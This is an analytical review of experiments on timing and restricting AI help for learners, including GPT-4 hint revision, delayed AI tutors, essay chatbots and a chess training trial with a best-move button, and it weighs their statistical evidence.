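The idea came from an earlier experiment by the same group. In *Bridging Learnersourcing and AI*, Singh, Brooks and colleagues (2023) studied 72 master's students in an online data-visualisation course. The students were to write two hints, a week apart, one from scratch and one by revising a hint from GPT-4. About half revised in the first week and the rest in the second. Each week, everyone saw the same faulty program, and the researchers warned students that GPT-4's hint might be wrong or incomplete.

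The table shows how useful the raters found the hints, on a scale from 1 to 7, and how many hints identified every mistake in the program.

| | Written alone | Revised from GPT-4's hint | GPT-4's own hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1, usefulness | 4.90 | 5.41 | 6 |
| Week 1, found every mistake | 48% | 66% | Yes |
| Week 2, usefulness | 3.72 | 4.00 | 4 |
| Week 2, found every mistake | 19% | 25% | No |

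The revised hints were slightly more useful than the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. Most were about as good as GPT-4's hint. In week 1, GPT-4's hint would have scored 6 unchanged, so revising it lowered the average. GPT-4 had found every mistake that week, yet a third of the revised hints left out at least one.

In a later talk, *The Impact of Student-AI Collaborative Feedback Generation on Learning Outcomes*, Singh, Brooks and Wang summarised the experiment as evidence that GPT-4's hints biased students and that inaccurate AI hints led to inaccurate student hints. The figures support the second claim only weakly. In week 2, when GPT-4 missed a mistake, students who revised its hint still found every mistake slightly more often than students who worked alone. That week's program had more mistakes, and the assignment no longer reminded students to label their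 axes, so the task was harder for everyone.

Unnecessary information is a better sign of bias. In week 2, GPT-4's hint contained some, as did 54% of the revised hints, compared with 33% of the hints that students wrote alone. But with only 60 students that week, the difference could be due to chance.

Some students noticed the influence. One complained that GPT-4 "pigeonholes me into a thought process" based on whatever its hint included, right or wrong. Another preferred to look for the mistakes alone and then perhaps see GPT-4's response. Still, about 55% liked the task better with the AI hint. The researchers suggested showing it as a second opinion, only after students had written their own.

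### Three ways to write a hint

Singh and colleagues tried this in September 2023, in a four-week online graduate course on data manipulation at the University of Michigan, and published the results in April 2026. Of the 101 students enrolled, 97 took part. They wrote hints in two different weeks, just after the deadline for a programming assignment, while their solutions were still fresh. Each hint earned 5% of the course grade, regardless of quality.

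For each student, software chose a faulty program from wrong solutions that students had submitted in earlier years, 12 for one assignment and 13 for the other. It picked the one most similar to the student's own correct solution, or to the instructor's if the student's was wrong. Similarity was the number of libraries and built-in functions that both programs used, divided by the number that either used. If one program used pandas (a Python library for working with tables), len, round and sum, and the other used pandas, len, round and max, they shared three of the five, a similarity of 0.6. The student then saw the correct and faulty programs side by side.

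After a warm-up exercise with examples of a good and a bad hint, students worked in one of three ways, which the researchers assigned at random:

- 30 students wrote their hints alone.
- 39 students had on-demand access, with a button that showed GPT-4's hint for the same program at any time.
- 28 students had deferred access. They wrote a hint alone, then saw GPT-4's hint, compared the two and revised their own.

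The researchers told both AI groups that GPT-4's hints could be wrong or incomplete. They prompted GPT-4 to write hints of fewer than 100 words that would help a beginner find the mistakes without giving away the full solution. They kept the prompt simple because they wanted to see how students would handle hints of varying quality. GPT-4's 25 hints averaged about 3.9 on the 1-to-7 scale that the researchers also used for students' hints. None scored 7, and 12 scored 3 or lower.

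GPT-4 could probably have written better hints. In *Automating Human Tutor-Style Programming Feedback*, Phung, Pădurean and colleagues (2023) tested it on 30 faulty programs from what appears to be one of the same exercises. With a simple prompt, 78% of its hints were good by their rubric, compared with 92% for human tutors. When the prompt also included a test the program had failed and a corrected version of the student's code, the share rose to 93%. Their rubric was different, so these percentages can't be converted to scores from 1 to 7.

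### How to score a hint

In the exercise that Phung and colleagues describe, students had to use data on children's vaccinations to calculate, separately for boys and girls, the ratio of vaccinated children who caught chickenpox to vaccinated children who did not. One student's program included only boys who had received exactly one dose of the vaccine, although the exercise asked for at least one, so its result for boys was 0.0093 instead of 0.0098.

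The rubric that Singh and colleagues used has two parts. One covers how many of the mistakes the hint points out and whether it adds anything unnecessary. The other covers communication, which means giving specific details without the full solution, using constructive language and avoiding repetition. Each step down in quality lowers the score by one point, except that harmful extra information lowers it by two, because it could teach the reader something false. A perfect hint scores 1, and a hint that points out no mistakes scores −6.

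The table applies this to three hints for the chickenpox program. The first paraphrases a hint from Phung and colleagues' system, and the other two are invented.

| Hint | Assessment | Score | On the 1-to-7 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Look again at how you select vaccinated children, especially the number of doses." | Finds the mistake, is specific and polite, adds nothing unnecessary | 1 | 7 |
| "Your filter for boys is just wrong. Also, replace any missing chickenpox answers with 'no'." | Finds the mistake but adds harmful advice (−2); is also vague and harsh (−2) | −4 | 2 |
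| "Try giving your variables clearer names." | Finds no mistake | −6 | 1 |

The second hint's extra advice is harmful because it would count children whose history is unknown as never having had chickenpox.

No hint scored −5, so the researchers converted the seven remaining scores to a scale from 1 to 7. This treats the step from −6 to −4 as equal to the step from −3 to −2. Two researchers agreed fairly well on a sample of the hints (kappa 0.78), and one of them then scored all the hints alone.

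The scores reflect experienced teachers' opinions of the hints. No struggling student received any of these hints, so the trial cannot show which would have helped. *Bridging Gaps Between Student and Expert Evaluations of AI-Generated Programming Hints* describes cases from a Python course in which experts rated an AI hint highly but the student found it unhelpful, for example because it ignored her main concern.

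### Better hints, but more work

Both AI groups wrote better hints than the students who worked without AI, and the deferred group had the highest average. The quality figures in the table are differences in rating points from the group without AI, adjusted for the week and for whether the program had one mistake or several.

| | No AI | On-demand access | Deferred access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hint quality | – | +0.75 | +1.10 |
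| Hints that found no mistake | about 45% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Median time, first task (minutes) | 11.1 | 11.6 | 27.7 |
| Median time, second task (minutes) | 10.1 | 10.3 | 12.7 |

After correction for multiple comparisons, the deferred group's advantage over the group without AI was statistically significant (p = 0.01), but the on-demand group's was not (p = 0.08). The deferred group was also significantly better than the group without AI at finding mistakes while leaving out unnecessary information.

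The comparison between the two AI groups matters most for judging the value of waiting, but it is inconclusive. The deferred group's hints were only about 0.35 points better than the on-demand group's, roughly the size of the statistical error in each estimate. The two groups also did not differ significantly at finding mistakes. The researchers would have needed about eight times as many students to detect a gap this small reliably.

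The students without AI were easy to outperform, since many of their hints were vague or missed trivial mistakes. Singh and colleagues suspect that some students wrote hints only to collect the points. A compulsory AI hint may have helped such students mainly by showing them a list of mistakes.

Singh and colleagues interpret the long first session as a sign of deeper engagement. They argue that writing two hints could be expected to take twice as long as writing one, but the deferred group took about two and a half times as long. But these students also had to read GPT-4's hint, which averaged 685 characters that week, and compare it with their own. This alone could explain the rest of the extra time.

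The difference had nearly disappeared by the second task. Students may have become more efficient, or they may have written a quick first hint because they knew GPT-4's was coming. The researchers did not time the two stages separately, so they cannot tell which. The figures for that week may also contain a typing error, because the paper gives exactly the same range for the middle half of the deferred group as for the middle half of the group without AI.

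### Copying and bias

Outright copying was rare. Singh and colleagues found that only a few students in the on-demand group had just reworded GPT-4's hint. Students' hints in the two AI groups averaged 246 to 372 characters, compared with 619 to 685 for GPT-4's, so most students cannot have pasted in the whole text.

In the on-demand group, about 20% of students never opened the AI's hint, and another 17% seemed to ignore it, since they left out mistakes that GPT-4 had explained correctly. Some of the students who ignored it wrote excellent hints, while others apparently were not trying.

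The researchers saw signs of harm from GPT-4's hint in about 17% of the on-demand group's hints, such as repetition, unnecessary information or a solution given away. In the deferred group, about 39% of students made changes that damaged their own hint. One student had asked the reader what a column in the vaccination data represented. After seeing GPT-4's hint, the student explained what the column contained and named the correct one. Another student deleted advice about a real mistake, possibly because GPT-4 had not mentioned it.

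The two figures are not directly comparable, because the researchers could see what students changed only in the deferred group, where everyone had written a first draft. If a student with on-demand access had planned to ask a good question but named the right column after reading GPT-4's hint, the researchers could not have known. The 17% may therefore be an underestimate. But the deferred group had to read the AI hint and revise, so the hint's weaknesses had more opportunity to spread to the students' own hints.

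Revision also improved the hints of about 52% of the deferred group, often because students pointed out mistakes they had missed or were more specific. The quality hardly changed for about 32%. Together with the 39% who made something worse, these figures add up to 123%, so many students must have improved their hint in one way and damaged it in another. A typical trade-off was to cover more mistakes but reveal more of the solution.

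A hint that gives away the answer is bad for the student who receives it, but writing it may not be bad for the writer's learning. A student who names the correct column has at least found out which column is correct. She has had less practice in explaining a mistake without solving it, but that is more a teaching skill than a data-handling one.

Students in both AI groups also struggled to find mistakes that GPT-4 had missed. One program rounded its result to five decimal places although the instructions said not to round. Most students with AI missed this, even though they had a correct program next to the faulty one. Singh and colleagues see this as possible over-reliance.

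This evidence would be stronger if it included how often students without AI caught the same mistakes. Most of the mistakes GPT-4 missed were logical errors that are hard to spot, and a student working alone might have missed them too. If students without AI had caught the rounding error far more often, it would be fair to blame the AI hint. The deleted advice is stronger evidence because the student had found the mistake before reading GPT-4's hint, though it is only one case.

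Some of the harm is avoidable. Singh and colleagues point out that newer models and better prompts could produce less repetitive hints. They also suggest showing students, after a first attempt, which parts of the faulty program are probably wrong, instead of a complete hint. Students would still have to explain each mistake themselves.

### No clear gain on the test

At the end of the course, 62 of the 97 students took a test of data manipulation and debugging, with six multiple-choice questions worth 10 points in total. The test was compulsory, but a misprint in the syllabus made some students think it was optional.

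The students who took the test differed somewhat in what they already knew, and the on-demand group had the lowest pre-test scores. The researchers therefore used a matching method to choose, from that group's 27 remaining students, 20 whose pre-test scores were closer to those of the other groups. The pre-test had different questions, on basic Python, so the two rows of scores cannot be compared to measure progress.

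| | No AI | On-demand access | Deferred access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students at the start | 30 | 39 | 28 |
| Took the final test | 20 | 27 | 15 |
| Missing | 33% | 31% | 46% |
| Included in the comparison | 20 | 20 | 15 |
| Pre-test score (out of 10) | 7.80 | 7.55 | 7.60 |
| Final test score (out of 10) | 5.70 | 4.75 | 5.67 |

The final scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.18). The deferred group and the group without AI had nearly identical averages. Because the trial was small, the true effect of deferred hints compared with no AI could be anything from a loss of about 1.3 points to a gain of about 1.2, so we can't conclude from it that the two methods are equally good.

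The on-demand group scored almost a point lower than the other two groups, or about 0.5 standard deviations. A loss that large is implausible for two writing tasks of about ten minutes each, since it would be more than twice the loss from plain GPT-4 in the Turkish trial. Chance probably explains at least part of the gap. A trial would need about 400 students in each group to have a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations.

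The group's claims about learning have become more cautious. In the summary of their earlier talk, Singh and colleagues wrote that having students write first "can lead to better learning outcomes" than constant access to AI hints. Their slides gave the same p-value of 0.18 for the same 55 students. In the 2026 paper, they report no significant differences in learning and call for a larger study.

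Missing students can also distort the comparison between groups. The What Works Clearinghouse, a US Department of Education programme that reviews research on teaching, distinguishes overall attrition, the share of all participants who drop out, from differential attrition, the difference in that share between groups. Here overall attrition was 36%, and the dropout rate was 13 percentage points higher in the deferred group than in the group without AI.

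Some students may have thought the test was optional, so those who took it were probably more diligent than those who skipped it. If every missing student would have scored one point below the average of those who took it, testing everyone would have lowered the deferred group's average by 0.46 points and the no-AI group's by 0.33, which would not change the conclusion. The distortion would be more serious if different kinds of students dropped out of each group, for example if the extra work had driven away the least interested students in the deferred group.

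Students in the deferred group revised their hints with GPT-4's hint in front of them, so the better hints are evidence only of how well they perform with AI help. Such gains need not carry over to work without it, as the proof-writing course studied by Chen and colleagues showed. Having students write a third hint without AI, for a new faulty program, would have tested whether they had become better at finding mistakes themselves.

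Students' opinions do not settle the question either. The group without AI was the most willing to do the task again and valued it most as debugging practice, although nearly half of the hints its students wrote identified no mistake. Fewer students in the deferred group found the task useful for practising data manipulation, perhaps because they spent part of their time judging GPT-4's hint. Nobody gave students feedback on their hints, so those who had missed every mistake had no way of knowing it.

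### Was it the delay?

Singh and colleagues recommend deferred access as a simple way to reduce over-reliance, but their deferred and on-demand groups differed in more than the timing of the help. Deferred students had to read GPT-4's hint, whereas a fifth of the on-demand group never opened it. Deferred students also had to revise their work, which was optional for on-demand students, and they spent more time on the first task.

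Part of the gap could arise because the deferred students had to read GPT-4's hint. If the on-demand students who never opened it failed to find any mistake about 45% of the time, as the group without AI did, they would account for 9 of the 25 percentage points in their group's failure rate. The rate among on-demand students who did open the hint would then be about 20%, closer to the deferred group's 12.5%.

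A fourth group would have separated these explanations. Its students would have written their own hint with GPT-4's on the screen from the start, and then had to compare the two and revise.

| Group | Wrote before seeing the AI hint | Had to read the AI hint | Had to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | No AI hint | No | No |
| On-demand access | Student's choice | No | No |
| Deferred access | Yes | Yes | Yes |
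| Missing group | No | Yes | Yes |

The missing group and the deferred group would differ only in whether students wrote a hint before seeing GPT-4's. If both found mistakes equally often, the benefit would come from making students read and revise, and there would be no need to delay the AI hint. If the deferred group found mistakes more often, the improvement would come from writing first. The researchers could also test whether writing first protects students from bias by counting how often each group missed the mistakes that GPT-4 had missed.

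The students who revised GPT-4's hints in the earlier experiment closely resembled this group. They were 0.3 to 0.5 rating points ahead of students who wrote alone, while the deferred group was 1.1 points ahead. The two experiments used different courses, programs and scoring rules, so the figures are not a fair test of whether writing first helps.

The trial's data may partly show why the deferred group did better. This group wrote its first hints under the same conditions as the group without AI, except that its students knew they would later have to compare their hint with GPT-4's. The researchers recorded those first hints but gave rubric scores only to the revised ones. If the first hints missed every mistake about 45% of the time, as in the group without AI, the improvement came after students read GPT-4's hint. A much lower rate would mean that students had made more effort from the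 start, perhaps because they expected the comparison.

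## Is it better to make students wait for AI help?

The hint-writing trial could not separate the effect of waiting from the effect of having to read GPT-4's hint and revise. Other researchers have varied the timing more directly, and their results conflict less than they seem to, because the students were waiting for different kinds of help. In one experiment, a ten-minute wait seemed to lower test scores. In another, students who could open a chatbot only at certain moments did much better than students who had it all the time.

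### Arguments for and against

The best-known argument for waiting comes from productive failure, a teaching method developed by the learning scientist Manu Kapur. Students try to solve a problem before anyone has taught them how, usually fail, and then get a lesson on it. A class that has never added fractions might spend twenty minutes inventing ways to combine 1/2 and 1/3 before the teacher introduces common denominators. The attempt brings out what students already know and where that knowledge falls short, which prepares them for the lesson. Struggling also adds mental load. Rotter and colleagues summarise Kapur's view that the method works only while this load stays low enough for students to keep trying.

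*When Problem Solving Followed by Instruction Works* (Sinha and Kapur, 2021) pooled 166 comparisons from 53 studies and found a moderate advantage for putting the problem before the lesson. An ETH Zurich press release, *Those who fail productively are all the wiser* (2021), describes a university course in which students could attempt extra problems before five key lectures each semester. About 60% did, and their pass rate was 20% higher than the 55% recorded in earlier years. But the problems may have had no effect if the keener students were the ones who volunteered. If "20% higher" means a rate of 66%, the class as a whole would still pass at 55% if about 39% of the other students passed.

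Another argument for delaying AI help is that it may lead students to judge the advice for themselves. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested "cognitive forcing functions", features that push people to reason for themselves instead of accepting an AI's recommendation. These reduced over-reliance more than explanations of the recommendation did, but people tended to like and trust a design less when they performed better with it. People who enjoy demanding thinking also benefited more, so the students most inclined to copy may gain least. The experiment measured decisions made with AI and did not test what people could later do alone.

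The main argument against waiting is that one misunderstanding can lead to others. A student who misreads a definition on the first page of a chapter may misread everything that depends on it. After a ten-minute wait, she may have several tangled questions, or none because she does not know where she went wrong. Immediate correction also got students through exercises faster in the old programming tutors. Productive failure limits the problem by ending the struggle with a full lesson. A chat window that unlocks after a delay does not guarantee a lesson, since the student may ask only for the answer.

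### What a student can wait for

The simplest rule locks the AI help for a fixed time. This is easy to build, but it does not require the student to do anything while she waits.

Software can withhold AI help until a student submits an attempt, as Cao and colleagues did. The student then has their own answer to compare with the AI's, unless they typed nonsense to unlock the help.

A more elaborate system monitors a student's progress and makes help available when she seems to need it. This can save students who are truly stuck from a long wait, but students may work out what triggers the help.

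### A ten-minute wait with a textbook

Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, tested making students wait a set time for AI help. In February 2025, 334 university students read five pages of an economics textbook in a laboratory at the Technical University of Berlin and took a 25-question baseline test. They then had 25 minutes to study seven more pages for a second test.

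One group had only the text, another also had an AI tutor from the start, and a third got the tutor after ten minutes of reading alone. The tutor ran on GPT-4 and looked up relevant passages in the course material before replying. Nobody could take notes or leave early. Everyone took the second test without the text or the tutor and earned €0.25 for each correct answer.

The researchers had registered a prediction that the wait would help. They reasoned that chatting is more fun than reading, so students with open access would turn to the tutor too soon. The results went the other way:

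| Group | Students | Test score compared with text only (sd) | Minutes before first message | Messages sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 112 | – | – | – |
| Tutor from the start | 102 | +0.34 | 5.7 | 6.1 |
| Tutor after ten minutes | 120 | +0.13 (not significant) | 11.2 | 7.0 |

The tutor group that had to wait scored 0.21 standard deviations lower than the one that did not (p = 0.066). If waiting made no difference, a gap at least this large would turn up in about one in 15 such experiments. The plausible range for the effect of the wait runs from a loss of about 0.4 standard deviations to almost zero. The experiment is good evidence that this particular wait did not help, and weaker evidence that it did harm.

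Students who had to wait ten minutes for the tutor sent a burst of messages when the chat window opened, then steadily fewer. Students who had the tutor from the start sent few messages at first and more as they went on. Fischer and colleagues think that questions had built up during the wait and that asking them all at once disrupted learning, while the other students could clear up each difficulty as it arose.

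That explanation is plausible, but the timing of students' messages isn't enough to confirm it. Some students may have been keen to try a tool they had been waiting for, or aware that they had only 15 minutes to use it. Fischer and colleagues also see the lower rate of messages per minute among students with open access as a sign of moderation. But both groups sent about the same number of messages, so much of the difference arises because students with open access had 25 minutes to send them instead of 15.

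Students who had to wait for the tutor scored lower even though, if anything, they asked better questions. Students with the tutor from the start used a larger share of their messages for summaries and other memory aids (about 7 percentage points more) and a smaller share for understanding concepts (about 8 points less), though both differences were only marginally significant.

Another possible explanation is that students who had to wait had less time for tutoring. Students with open access had about 19 minutes left after their first message, while those who had to wait had about 14. Including a group that had the tutor for only the first 15 minutes would have shown whether the order or the amount of help mattered.

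The students thought it was better to wait. After the test, those who had studied with the text alone said students should read for about 17 of the 25 minutes before using an AI tutor, and those who had used the tutor said about 15.5. The group that did best had started asking the tutor questions after less than six minutes. Students who had waited were about as confident in their scores as those who had not, so a survey of their confidence would not have revealed the difference.

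Students spent the ten-minute wait reading a clear explanation, so it did not test productive failure, in which students work on a problem before they get the explanation. The text also contained no exercises that the tutor could do for them, so the main danger of early access was absent.

### Early or late help with an essay

Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, separated the effect of when people get help from the effect of how much they get. They asked 393 American adults to imagine they were on a city council. A company that had polluted the water supply was offering a settlement if the city dropped its lawsuits, and each participant wrote an essay for or against accepting it. They had seven documents to draw on, some of them unreliable or irrelevant.

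Participants could ask a GPT-4o chatbot questions about the documents for the first third of the session, the last third, the whole session or not at all. Half the groups had 10 minutes, which felt rushed, and half had 30. Essays earned a point for each valid argument, reference to a document and judgement of a source's reliability, and lost a point for each invented claim, writing error or repetition. Afterwards, participants summarised as many of the documents as they could remember.

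| | Chatbot first | Chatbot throughout | Chatbot last | No chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay score, 10 minutes | 3.80 | 3.49 | 1.86 | 2.75 |
| Essay score, 30 minutes | 4.51 | 4.71 | 5.77 | 5.76 |
| Documents remembered (of 7), 10 minutes | 1.96 | 1.85 | 1.94 | 2.11 |
| Documents remembered (of 7), 30 minutes | 2.23 | 2.03 | 2.56 | 2.99 |

When people had 10 minutes to write an essay, those who started with the chatbot wrote better essays than those who got it at the end. The late group had about three minutes with it, and 38% of them reported that they could not use it effectively. When people had 30 minutes, those who started alone wrote better essays.

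The overall reversal is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). The evidence that early access hurts when students have plenty of time is weaker, because no two groups' essay scores differed significantly in the 30-minute sessions after correction for multiple comparisons.

The essays suggest why extra time helped so little when people started with the chatbot. Zhi and colleagues counted the arguments that did not appear in the chatbot's replies. People who began alone produced about two more of these with 30 minutes than with 10, while people who began with the chatbot produced almost no more (0.28 with early access and 0.07 with continuous access). The early-access and late-access groups both had 20 minutes alone, but the early-access group had them after using the chatbot. Seeing the chatbot's arguments first may have stopped people from looking for others.

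Late access also made essays less one-sided than no access did, although the two groups made about the same number of arguments. Before the chatbot became available, eight of the 48 people with late access had written only arguments against the settlement. They then added an average of about two arguments in favour, which also appeared in the chatbot's replies.

Most groups wrote their essays with AI available, so the essay scores measure practice performance. The memory test comes closer to measuring learning, and its only significant difference was between people who had the chatbot throughout and people without it. Participants received a flat fee, so they had little reason to remember the documents after finishing the essay.

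### Trying first, then reading the explanation

One way to make math students wait for help is to have them try the problem first. Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Math Education with Large Language Models*, a preregistered experiment with 1,200 participants. They varied whether participants attempted each practice problem before or after seeing the answer, and whether the answer came with an explanation from a language model. Everyone then took a test on new questions. The explanations helped most when people had tried the problem first, but they also helped people who read them before trying.

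The result is consistent with Cao and colleagues' finding that direct explanations worked better than layered feedback. The two experiments support asking students for one real attempt and then explaining the solution, but not delaying the explanation further.

### A program that opened the chat

Rotter and colleagues used a program to control when some students could get AI help. Their 105 university students, mostly undergraduates, read three texts of about 650 words on social media and self-image and answered three multiple-choice questions on each. Students had to answer each question correctly before seeing the next. One group could use a chatbot based on the small model Mistral 3 14B throughout, and another never could. For the third group, the program determined when, if at all, the chat would open during each text.

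The researchers trained the program by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to maximize its points. It practised on simulated students, which the researchers built from nine pilot participants' data using the knowledge-tracing method from the older tutoring systems. The program gained points for opening the chat after a student had struggled and for mixing texts with and without AI. It lost points for opening the chat too early or letting a student take too long. It based its decisions on a student's wrong answers, how long she had spent and whether she had used the chatbot on earlier texts.

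After the three texts, the students played a drawing game meant to clear their short-term memory, and then took a test without AI.

| | Chatbot always open | Program decided | No chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 36 | 37 | 32 |
| Test score (0 to 8) | 4.03 | 5.11 | 5.25 |
| Messages to the chatbot | 11.3 | 2.5 | 0 |

The group whose AI access the program controlled did better than the group with constant access (d = 0.59, p = 0.014), but no better than the group without AI. Rotter and colleagues suggest that timed access may still be better than no AI, because students with timed access made fewer mistakes while practising. That difference disappeared when they adjusted for gender, because the groups had different gender mixes.

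It is also unclear whether the timing mattered. In the group with the program, 43% of students never used the chatbot, either because the chat stayed closed or because they chose not to. The group sent about a fifth as many messages as the students with constant access, so the result may show only that less AI was better than more. Opening the chat just as often but at random moments would have tested whether the program's timing helped.

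The instructions may have widened the gap, because the researchers strongly urged students to use the chatbot whenever it was available, in any way they found helpful. Students with constant access sometimes asked for summaries, while those in the program's group never did, presumably because they had already read the text by the time the chat opened.

The statistics probably overstate how certain the result is. The students came in nine sessions, and everyone in a session was in the same group, but the analysis treats students as if the researchers had assigned them individually. If 10% of the variation in scores came from differences between sessions, such as the time of day, then with about 12 students per session, the variance of each group's average would be about 2.1 times as large as the analysis assumes. The p-value would rise from 0.014 to about 0.09.

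One participant noticed that the chat opened after several wrong answers and was tempted to answer wrongly on purpose. The students who typed 1, 2, 3, 4 into Cognitive Tutors used a similar shortcut. Few students are likely to learn the trick in a single session of under an hour, but a class that used the system all term probably would.

### A button that showed the best move

Stefanos Poulidis studied AI help over twelve weeks with Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani, who both also worked on the Turkish trial. They recruited 216 members of chess clubs, about half of them aged 18 or younger, to train at home against a chess program that adjusted to their level. Glessmer (2026) reports in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)* that players received $10 for taking part and could earn bonuses of up to $150.

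*AI-Enabled Chess Training* describes the platform and its two similar conditions. In both, the program alerted players to important positions where a best move existed, without showing the move. After they moved, it either confirmed that they had found the best move or showed them the one they had missed and explained it. One randomly chosen group also had a button that revealed the best move before they played.

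The trial tests control over answers and cannot show what a delay would do, because players either had the button from the first game or never had it. It does compare two times at which a player might see the solution, since everyone could see it after moving but only one group could see it before.

*How On-Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*, Poulidis's article for INSEAD Knowledge, reports that the players with the button improved by 30% and the others by 64%. The article describes these as gains in performance and adds that the players with the button did substantially worse in tests without AI. The platform included both quizzes and test games, and neither account specifies which the percentages refer to, so they cannot be converted into standard deviations and compared with the effects in other trials. The gap is clearly large, though, and Knowledge at Wharton adds that it remained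 when the researchers tested the players again weeks after the training ended.

In the first week, players with the button asked for the best move about five times per game. By the twelfth week they asked about eleven times, or once every three or four moves. They did better than the other group in practice games at first, but the others gradually caught up.

Players with the button also played 24% fewer training games. If improvement were proportional to games played, this alone would have cut the gain from 64% to about 49%, accounting for a little under half of the gap. The rest would have to come from learning less per game. The researchers trace the loss mainly to requests on positions that were hard but within the player's reach, and found that requests on very easy or very hard positions did little harm. This finding is less certain than the main comparison because players chose when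 to press the button.

Players who had spent more hours a week on chess before the study lost less, but stronger players lost as much as weaker ones. Glessmer reports that both groups improved more than club members who had not joined the training. So the button reduced the programme's benefit without cancelling it, though people who sign up for extra training may be more motivated than those who do not.

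Many players knew how the button affected them. Asked what kind of training they would choose in future, 40% of those who had the button picked a version with no tips. *Taking the Easy Way Out* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2026) gives a formal model of why someone might want fewer options, using the example of junior researchers who can use AI to get through a project without learning from it. An extra option normally can't make someone worse off, because they can ignore it, but it can if ignoring it takes effort.

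In an invented example, a player gains 10 from finding a move herself and 6 from seeing the answer. Without a button that shows the answer, she gets 10. If the effort of resisting the button takes away 3, she gets 7 even though she never presses it. If the effort takes away 5, resisting would leave her with 5, so she does better to press the button and get 6. She gets less than 10 in both cases, so she would be right to ask for the button's removal. Fudenberg and Levine also show that AI can increase learning in some cases, so temptation does not always lead to a loss of skill.

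Knowledge at Wharton also concludes that delays or limits could help, for instance a 30-second wait before each hint or a cap on requests per session. The trial did not test either. A delay might make players less tempted to press the button, or they might just wait out the 30 seconds.

### Explanations, answers and habits

The results look less contradictory when set side by side. The last column compares students who had to wait for AI help, or whose access to it was restricted, with students who had it from the start.

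| Study | What came before the help | What the help could give away | Length | Effect of waiting or restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fischer and colleagues | Ten minutes of reading | Explanations of the text | 25 minutes | Lower test scores (p = 0.066) |
| Zhi and colleagues, longer sessions | 20 minutes of work alone | Arguments for the essay | 30 minutes | Higher essay and memory scores than with early help, but not significantly |
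| Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues | An attempt at the problem | The answer, with or without an explanation | Practice problems, then a test | Explanations more useful |
| Rotter and colleagues | Usually some struggle with the questions | Answers to the questions | About an hour | Higher test scores |
| Chess trial | A move by the player | The best move | 12 weeks | Larger gains |

The content of the help probably matters most. The tutor in Berlin could clarify a text, but students had no exercise to hand over to it, so making them wait withheld only explanations. In Barcelona and in the chess trial, the help could give students the answer they were supposed to work out, so restricting it preserved practice they would otherwise have skipped. Glessmer notes that a chess engine gives a clearly correct move and that winning is an obvious reward. She suggests that AI could do less harm if it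 offered things to consider, as a fellow student might.

Help that reveals little can still give away part of the answer. The sparse help in the puzzle experiment by Wu and colleagues did this, and it did not improve learning. A good alert directs students' attention but leaves the reasoning to them, as the chess program's alert did when it showed a player where to think and left her to choose the move.

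Several of the studies changed both when students got help and how much they used. The Berlin experiment comes closest to varying only the timing, because its two tutor groups sent similar numbers of messages, and it found no benefit from waiting. The largest benefits came from studies in which one group got far fewer answers.

A short study can also miss a habit that takes time to form. The Berlin students read for almost six minutes before using the tutor, but they were in a laboratory they could not leave and were paid for each correct answer. The chess players showed some restraint in their first week, but their use more than doubled over the next eleven weeks. An experiment that ends after one session may therefore make open access look better than it is. A student at home with a deadline is also more like the rushed participants in the essay experiment, who wrote better essays when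 they got help early.

Longer exposure does not always produce a clear loss, though. In the proof-writing course that Chen, Judicke and colleagues studied, students with early access to the AI tools scored about 2.5 points lower on the unaided midterm than students who waited several weeks, after adjustment for their earlier exam. The plausible range runs from 5.6 points lower to 0.7 higher, so waiting may have helped slightly or made no difference. About a fifth of the students with early access never used the tools, which would shrink any difference between the groups.

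### A trial that varies both timing and accuracy

None of these experiments tests whether waiting protects students from wrong answers, but a trial registered in April 2026 would. In *AI Assistance and Student Problem Solving*, Elif Kubilay and Ipek Mumcu (2026) planned to recruit about 2,500 pupils aged 16 to 18 between April and June 2026. Each pupil solves one problem with access to an AI-generated solution and then a second problem without it, earning rewards for both. The registration contains no results.

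Researchers randomly assign pupils to five groups of about 500. One group works without AI, and each of the others can see a correct or an incorrect AI solution, either from the start or after a fixed delay. The researchers will record whether each pupil entered an answer before looking at the solution and, if the two disagreed, whether the pupil changed it. If a delay works by giving pupils time to commit to an answer, those who waited should adopt the incorrect solution less often.

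The trial is large enough to detect a difference of about 8.8 percentage points between any two groups, if half of the pupils would otherwise answer correctly. Pooling the correct and incorrect versions would lower this to about 6 points for the effect of timing alone. The trial could detect that the delay matters more when the solution is wrong only if the delay's effect were about 12 points larger in that case.

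The delay is timed, so some pupils may spend it doing nothing, and the record of early answers will show how many. The trial is better suited to studying judgement than learning. A pupil can show on the first problem whether she accepts a wrong solution, but one practice problem gives her little chance to learn anything that would change her answer to the second.
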